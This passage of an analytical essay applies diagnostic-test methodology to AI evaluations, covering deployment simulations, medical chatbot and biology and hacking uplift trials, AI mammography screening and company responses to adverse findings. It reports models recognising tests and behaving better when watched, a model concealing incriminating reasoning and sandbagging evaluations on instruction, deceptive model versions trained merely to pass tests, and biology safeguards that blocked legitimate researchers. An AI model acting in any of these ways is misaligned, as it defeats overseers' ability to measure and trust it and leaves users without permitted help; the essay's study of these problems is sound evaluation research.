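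The simulation has changed again since then. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the method had changed too much by the time the outcomes came in. OpenAI also forecasts no calculator hacking for GPT-5.6, the category in which an earlier version of the simulation had been most wrong.

A more basic problem is that the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all lies about tools, it will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, so the two figures will agree even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, but agreement between forecast and outcome is not further evidence that they are accurate. For several categories, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to judge what the model intended, so a model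 whose reasoning revealed less would look better in both the forecast and the outcome.

Human reviewers could check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, but when the behaviour is rare, a sample of unflagged replies can miss it. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged replies and found nothing wrong, the true rate among such replies could still be as high as 370 per 100,000, higher than any rate in the table. It would be more efficient to have the grader score how suspicious each reply is, then have reviewers oversample the replies just below the flagging threshold and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

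The sample also excludes business customers, programming agents, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. According to the announcement, the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### When a person has to use the answer

METR's maintainers judged finished code, and OpenAI's grader judged single replies. When a patient asks a chatbot about a headache, the outcome that matters is what the patient decides to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in 1,298 UK adults.

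Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios describing symptoms, then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another AI model played the patient.

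| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI-simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People who were not assigned a model chose the right level of care about as often as people who were, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts suggest why users didn't benefit more from the models' medical knowledge. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important symptoms in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but they typically suggested two or more conditions, and only a third of the suggestions were right. Users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two people described symptoms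 of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

If the index test is a medical benchmark and the reference standard is how well people do with the model, the benchmark fails badly here. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and some scores above 80% corresponded to user results below 20%. Simulated patients were little better as a predictor, since their success in choosing a level of care was only weakly related to real people's and their success in naming conditions was unrelated.

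The study does well on several of the steps. The doctors' answers were independent of the models, the same standard applied to every response, and participants did not know which model they had. But the participants were not ill. The doctors had also revised each scenario until the right level of care was unambiguous, which makes for a solid reference standard but removes the borderline cases that a Phase III study most needs. And three models are too few to establish whether a model with a higher exam score helps its users more. The comparison is mostly between scenarios. (The random assignment concerned access to a chatbot, not access to a test result, so this is not a Phase IV study of MedQA.)

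The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Greater capability may not solve the problem, since the models already gave nearly all the right answers when they had the full scenario. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but somebody would have to repeat the study to find out. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on medical urgency, with exam-style instructions and with messages like those a patient might send, and found that the measured failure rate depended on the format as well as the model. The researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves, so the study does not cover the ways real patients leave things out.

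Studies with people are slow and expensive. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) cites the results of Bean and colleagues as a reason to build controlled interactive benchmarks as a step before human studies. In its own test, doctors in specialist training diagnosed 48% of 60 difficult cases by questioning a simulated patient, compared with 27% for AI models. Such a benchmark at least requires a model to ask for information, and a model that fails it may not be worth a human study. A pass is harder to interpret, because the only simulated patients compared with real people in these studies behaved differently from them.

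### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model can behave better when it is being tested. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine in ten tests and is always honest in those. Its measured deception rate will be 0.2%, so it will pass if the developer's cut-off is 1%.

To measure how easily a model can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The likelihood ratio is about 18, so GPT-5.2 detects tests much better than BNP detects heart failure. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

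A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one in the middle of a task. In one group of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this might be such a test in 1.2% of cases. The figure was 26.8% in a second group and 0.018% in real conversations. Recognising a test can distort a score only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI's alignment researchers point to tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 where this recognition had influenced the results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that some alignment training in experiments with o3 at least doubled the model's awareness of being evaluated.

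The most direct remedy is to test on real conversations, as the deployment simulation does. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, and Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools.

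Agents are harder to fool because their actions have consequences. If a model asks to delete a file, the tester must either allow it, which risks the harm the test is meant to predict, or fake the result convincingly. OpenAI has another model invent the responses of files, websites and programs. When that model was given only the conversation, a judge comparing simulated and real transcripts mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With a copy of the software, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 42%.

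These results may not hold for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, it succeeded. A low rate of remarks about being tested is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than for GPT-5.2. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, noting that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

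### Scores that selection has used up

Tenderness was useless on the surgical wards because the referring doctors had already used it to decide whom to send. A test can similarly become useless among released models if developers use its scores to decide which models to release.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model, and 20 of them are deceptive. A behaviour test flags 16 of the 20, along with 8 of the 80 honest versions, and the developer discards every version it flagged. Of the 76 versions left, 4 are deceptive, so the share has fallen from 20% to about 5%. All 76 passed the test, so if a customer runs it on them again and gets the same results, it will miss all 4 deceptive versions, and its sensitivity in this group will be zero. A pass then gives the customer no information beyond the fact that the developer released the model.

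The problem is worse if the developer trains on the test. Suppose the developer keeps the 24 flagged versions and trains them until they pass. Of the 16 deceptive ones, 8 become honest and 8 learn only to behave well on this kind of test. All 100 versions now pass, but 12 are deceptive: those 8 and the 4 that the test had originally missed. A Phase III study done before the training would be quite misleading about what a pass means afterwards.

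Capability benchmarks have the same weakness. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models certainly got better at programming in that time, but the score doesn't show how much of the rise came from that and how much from choosing models and training methods that do well on such tasks. The top score is also suspiciously high. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give only 70%, so at least ten points must come from broken ones. Some of those points come from tests that check too little. For the rest, models must have met requirements that the instructions left out or contradicted, by luck, good guessing or having seen the solution in training. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding that models had probably already seen much of SWE-bench Verified, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

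The usual reply is to hold some tests back. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used fixed sets of prompts to measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each set were written by an AI attacker that had played no part in producing the training data. Astra refused most of these too, which is decent evidence that its resistance extends beyond the attackers it trained against.

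Held-out tests can also help a developer decide which of its other tests to keep. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that gains on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, predicted gains on held-out evaluations much better than gains on the older HealthBench did. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose by 8.7 points on the newer test and by 0.4 on the older one. Still, this result relates scores on one test to scores on other tests, not to how well users do.

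A held-out test also becomes less informative with reuse. If a version does poorly on it and the developer changes the training and tries again, the developer is selecting on that test as well, even if no question from it ever enters the training data. An outside group could slow this down by holding the questions itself and reporting only one result per release. Fresh tasks help too, such as software problems that arose after the model's training ended.

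Real use keeps producing situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that staff began to use internally. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring access. Because OpenAI had both the failures and the new tests while it was fixing the model, a good score on those tests is weaker evidence than a further period of use in which people check a sample of the tasks that the monitors did not flag.

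## Phase III for dangerous-capability evaluations: when the harm cannot be observed

Nobody can check a dangerous-capability evaluation the way a company can have programmers review AI-written code, or the way OpenAI can count how often a released model lies about its tools. The target condition is that a model would contribute substantially to a rare and severe harm, such as an epidemic started on purpose. Evaluators cannot cause the harm to find out whether the model helps, and if they wait for someone else to cause it, they learn the answer too late.

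Waiting to see whether harm occurs would also provide little evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. Suppose the yearly chance of an outbreak were 1% without such a model and 2% with it (both figures are invented). The chance of ten years without an outbreak would be 90% in the first case and 82% in the second. Ten years without an outbreak would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the model was dangerous.

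### Substitutes for a reference standard

Evaluators therefore compare scores with something they can observe.

| Substitute | What researchers observe | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on a harmless stand-in task | Whether people with the model do better than people without it | The task may be easier or harder than a real attack, and the participants may be unlike real attackers |
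| Expert judgement | Specialists' estimates of whether a plan or a piece of advice would work | Nobody can check the estimates against real attacks |
| Incidents and misuse reports | Attempts that developers, companies or police notice | Skilled attackers escape notice, and safeguards prevent some of the harm |

An uplift trial can serve as the reference standard for a cheaper test, such as a set of virology questions. (Like the study of medical chatbots, it is not a Phase IV study, because what it randomises is access to a model.)

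Incident reports can make an accurate evaluation look wrong. If doctors treat everyone who tests positive and the treatment works, few of those patients fall ill, and the test will seem to have raised false alarms. The same happens when a developer puts strong safeguards on every model that scores high. A lack of incidents doesn't show whether the models were harmless or the safeguards worked.

### A trial scored on the benchmark's own questions

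Two biology trials published in 2026 show how much the choice of substitute matters.

| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Comparison | AI and internet against internet only | AI and internet against internet only |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Outcome | Score on eight sets of benchmark tasks | Success at physical laboratory tasks |
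| Success with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% completed the core sequence |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% completed the core sequence |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues ran the computer-based trial. Ten people without a science background took the written tests, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single long task. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracy percentages is about 3.5.

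On the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, compared with about 0.22 for virologists. These scores alone do not show that a model with a high VCT score can give a novice something like a virologist's ability, or that the trial has therefore validated the test.

The outcome consisted of the VCT's own questions. This creates what medical researchers call *incorporation bias*, in which the index test forms part of the reference standard, so the two agree more than they should. If the cardiologists in the emergency department study had used the BNP level to decide who had heart failure, BNP would have looked like an excellent test for it. Similarly, a model that can answer VCT questions can raise a novice's VCT score by supplying answers to copy. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the participants, gets 44% on the test by itself,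 so novices who had copied its answers would probably have beaten the novices in the trial.

This criticism applies to one use of the trial, not to the trial itself. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure whether people can get good answers from these models, and found that people can. They call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

One of their own results suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task. On a long virology design problem, participants scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need for AI's help in finding the right source. The evidence is weak because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

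### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, avoided incorporation bias by testing people on hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

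The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, this comparison alone provides very little evidence. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the success rate they found in the internet group, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, but theirs had only about 76 per group.

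After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the success rate 1.42-fold for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32-fold for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task, AI could have done anything from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, but a modest benefit is most likely. Other results also suggest a benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

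The trial also gives a rare check on expert judgement. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence, so they expected AI to more than double the success rate. Both forecasts were too high. After the forecasters learned the results and saw each other's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. It is reassuring that they were willing to update, but their agreement doesn't show that the new estimates are accurate.

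### What the laboratory result says about benchmarks

By the summer of 2025, several of the models in the trial had outscored virologists on the VCT. The laboratory result therefore counts against the inference that a novice can do experts' work with a model that beats the experts on such questions. An evaluator who used the virologists' score as the cut-off for "multiplies a novice's chances several times over" would probably have got a false positive.

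The trial did not measure the VCT's accuracy, which would require filling in the usual table of dangerous and harmless models with high and low scores. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models or use several at once, so the trial compared one bundle of high-scoring models with no AI. It therefore fills only one cell of the table, with one probable false positive. That is not enough to estimate specificity, and the trial cannot provide an estimate of sensitivity because it included no models known to be dangerous.

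All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment is often the most useful thing to show an adviser. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that a trial like this measures the model's capability and the users' skill together, so it may understate what more practised users could achieve. The trial may also overstate the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

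*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, suggests that many people failed because they used the wrong materials. A lack of *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire only by practice, therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials for one of the tasks, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The participants' notebooks and conversations showed that many of the 56 had also asked for several wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had made the correct choices in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 41%.

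Models could have worked out from text which materials to choose, but they often gave bad advice about it. A reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If so, the limits of 2025 models partly explain the low success rate, and a repeat of the trial could have a different result. However, the reanalysis, by SecureBio (which runs the VCT) and the research institute RAND, relies on old transcripts, and better advice might only have moved people on to the next step they could not do.

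### Newer models, graded by experts

No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to be public yet. The later trials test only written plans, which specialists grade.

The largest comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with limited scientific training to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a model and another used a search engine. A third group started with the search engine and revised its plans with the model a day later, so the researchers could distinguish help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them.

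Some of the plans written with AI were rated on a par with expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public sources in only one of the four domains, radiological. A developer that looked only at the quality of a model's advice would have been more alarmed than one that compared the model with a search engine. Blind grading keeps the specialists from favouring one group, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share. If they all overestimate how often a tidy plan works in practice, they will overrate every group's plans. The forecasts for the laboratory trial suggest that such overestimates are common.

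In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a smaller trial, the one in which 17 of 20 novices scored zero. It compared novices using the company's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. A specialist graded each plan against 14 requirements it would have to meet to work in a laboratory. One person scored 56 of the Kimi group's roughly 66 points, so the comparison depends mostly on who happened to be in which group. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could only test whether Beam adds danger beyond what people can already download. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

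### Hacking, where people can check the results

Computer security is a much better place to look for a reference standard. Someone who claims to have found a flaw in a program can show it to the program's maintainers, and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) either works or doesn't. Companies also use AI models every day to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for that purpose and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities and reaches different conclusions about each.

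It combined about 15 benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were almost saturated. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

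No good unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at real use instead, counting the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after the model became available. This is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it looks, because Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

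The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned it with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. That is plausible, but curl is a little like Wagner's surgical ward, because the earlier tools had removed the flaws that were easiest for an AI to find. The result is therefore weaker evidence about software that nobody has scanned. To separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, researchers could give an old and a new model the same unscanned programs and the same amount of money, and let maintainers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

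Even a study like that would only establish whether a model can find and exploit flaws. The target condition is that the model would help attackers do serious damage, which also depends on who the attackers are and how quickly companies repair their software. The best evidence on less skilled attackers comes from a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to carry out three complete attacks and gave half of the participants AI. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The models were from 2025, before the jump that Epoch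 AI describes, so this trial has the same weakness as the one in the biology laboratory, which is that developers release a stronger model before researchers know how much the previous one helps people.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers have to decide before such evidence exists. A writer at METR notes that low scores on biology benchmarks used to help developers rule out danger, but that models now beat experts on most of these tests. The laboratory trial showed that a high score does not establish danger, so developers are left with a positive result on a test of unknown specificity.

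Anthropic assumes that a danger is present if it cannot rule the danger out, and this policy has already affected several releases. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give substantial help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the same reasoning to two thresholds. Anthropic judges that the model has passed the lower one, which is for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it, "with some uncertainty", and put the same biological safeguards on the general version, Fable 5.1, as on its predecessor. In June, Anthropic had called this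 judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and believed that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The rule-out logic is harder to apply at the higher threshold, because somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 30% chance that the model is above that threshold, and these would call for different decisions.

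The main argument for caution is that missing a dangerous model does much more harm than restricting a safe one. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million in lost work and prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. In the invented example of 60 borderline models, a score below 50 left a 10% chance of danger, so even a model that passed would need safeguards. At the strictest cut-off, none of the eight cleared models was dangerous, but with so few models, the true share of dangerous models among those cleared could be as high as 37%. No result in the example would therefore justify leaving the safeguards off.

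The case is stronger because a laboratory trial takes months, and companies may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. METR's author therefore wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, and proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building a major biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. The plan depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release, so it would not work for an open-weight model, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

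Cautious safeguards mostly burden people who are not attackers. Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. At the launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes everyone who used the model to write code or letters. For a biologist asking about biology, the share would have been close to 100%.

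Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had therefore soon come to consider most of the original blocks unnecessary. It is harder to say whether they were a mistake in June, since a developer can loosen strict safeguards once it knows more, but may learn from an attack that its safeguards were too loose. Scientists who needed the model during those two months still went without it.

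Caution also achieves less if determined people can get around the safeguards. In the computer-based biology trial, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in doing so. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so the safeguards at least slowed them down. Both trials used models from 2025. Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can now apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For these users, Anthropic has to judge the applicant as well as what the model can do.

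## Phase IV: does testing lead to better outcomes?

The Phase IV question is whether outcomes are better when somebody runs the test than when nobody does. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards stopped anyone, or whether the company would have added them without the tests. A study of the tests' accuracy would not settle either point.

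### What has to vary

Sackett and Haynes's Phase IV design compares patients who get a test with similar patients who do not, as the Basel trial of BNP did. For an AI evaluation, researchers would compare how much harm follows releases that undergo the evaluation with how much follows similar releases that do not.

An uplift trial can serve as a reference standard in Phase III, but it doesn't answer the Phase IV question because it varies access to a model rather than whether the model is evaluated. Nobody in the laboratory trial with 153 novices made a decision because of an evaluation, so the result would have been the same if no one had evaluated the models.

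Better detection does not guarantee a better outcome. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) describes a trial that compared two ways of looking for blood clots in the leg. Ultrasound plus a blood test found 4% more clots than repeated ultrasound alone, but patients in the two groups did equally well. An accuracy study would have counted each extra clot found as a success, even though these were probably small clots in the calf that would have caused no trouble.

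### A trial in which AI was part of the test

A large recent trial from Sweden, in which an AI system was part of the test, comes close to a full Phase IV study. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI system sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Every woman had a mammogram, so the trial compares screening with and without AI and cannot show whether screening itself is worthwhile.

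*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers not found at screening but detected before the next scheduled round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

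| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly met that standard.

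The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of these (*overdiagnosis*) also raises sensitivity. If all of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had not changed, sensitivity would have risen from 74% to 78%.

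*Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2022) suggests reading the detection rate and the interval cancer rate together. If a new technology finds more cancers at screening and fewer appear between screenings, at least some of the extra cancers were important. If it finds more and the interval rate stays the same, the extra ones were probably slow-growing or harmless. The Swedish result lies between these patterns. There was one fewer interval cancer for about every seven additional cancers found at screening, but the confidence interval is so wide that the true ratio could be quite different. The other six may be cancers that the next round would have caught anyway, or they may be overdiagnosis. Results from the next round would help show which, because it would find fewer cancers if AI had only found them earlier.

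Interval cancers are a better outcome measure than detection because most of them cause symptoms and they tend to grow faster than cancers found at screening, but they are still a stand-in for deaths. The UK National Screening Committee's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) gives the goal of any cancer screening programme as fewer deaths from cancer, and the committee wants evidence on deaths before it recommends one. The Swedish trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. A programme that is short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the AI system just to reduce workload, if it accepts a small risk that the system misses more of the dangerous cancers.

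### From a result to less harm

*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) divides the path from a test to a patient's health into steps. Someone administers the test, a doctor makes a diagnosis from the result and other evidence, and then someone chooses a treatment and carries it out. The test's benefit can disappear at any step.

In one of Sackett and Haynes's examples, a scan identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help. The scan should have spared those patients an operation, but surgeons opened just as many chests as they did without it, because they still wanted to confirm the finding in the usual way, by operating. The researchers had recorded the surgeons' decisions, so they knew that the scan had not failed. In another example, a laboratory method was meant to distinguish viral from bacterial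 chest infections sooner, but patients did not get treatment any earlier because their doctors preferred to wait for the slower bacterial results.

For an AI evaluation to improve outcomes, its result has to lead to a decision, then to a safeguard or a delay, and then to less harm. Much of the potential benefit can be lost between these steps. Suppose that 10 of 100 models due for release would each lead to a serious incident under ordinary safeguards.

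| Step | Incidents it could still prevent |
|---|---|
| The evaluation flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models | 8 |
| Developers act on 6 of the 8 results | 6 |
| The added safeguards or delays work in half of those cases | 3 |
| Developers would have prevented 2 of the 3 without the evaluation | 1 |

A test with 80% sensitivity has reduced the number of incidents from eight to seven. Developers would have prevented two others without the test. Making the test more sensitive would achieve little. If it had flagged all ten models and everything else had stayed in proportion, it would have prevented 1.25 incidents instead of 1. Getting developers to act on every result, or building safeguards that work more often, would help more.

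The last row is the easiest to forget. A developer's staff use a model for weeks before release and may notice a danger without any formal evaluation, just as many patients in the BNP trials got the right diagnosis without a blood test.

### What companies do with adverse findings

Researchers have studied the step from result to decision more directly than any other. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and independent evaluators released between March 2023 and August 2026. The Belfer researchers extracted 1,120 findings about leading models and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria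 for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and credited the finding. The researchers traced some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

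This is good evidence that companies rarely acknowledge outside findings in a way that anyone can check, but much weaker evidence that they ignore them. A company might fix a fault without crediting the people who found it, before their report comes out, or in its next model. It might also keep quiet about a security weakness to avoid advertising it. The same problem affects other research that relies on public documents. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, invited 178 companies to correct the record its researchers had compiled, and still concludes that it probably underestimates what companies do.

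The lack of a public response is stronger evidence of inaction if companies usually document the actions they take. If they always did, they would have acted on only the 25 findings with a public response, or 14% of the 179. If they instead documented and credited one action in four (an invented figure), they would have acted on 100 findings, including 75 of the 154 without a public response. A finding without a response would then be about as likely to have led to action as not.

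Public documents can also make companies look better than they are. *Unmitigated?* notes that a company may acknowledge a risk without having done anything effective about it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate, so even the 25 documented responses may need checking.

The Belfer study also leaves out the evaluations developers run themselves before a release, which probably influence the most decisions. Because it has no comparison group, it cannot show what companies would have done about the same faults if nobody had reported them.

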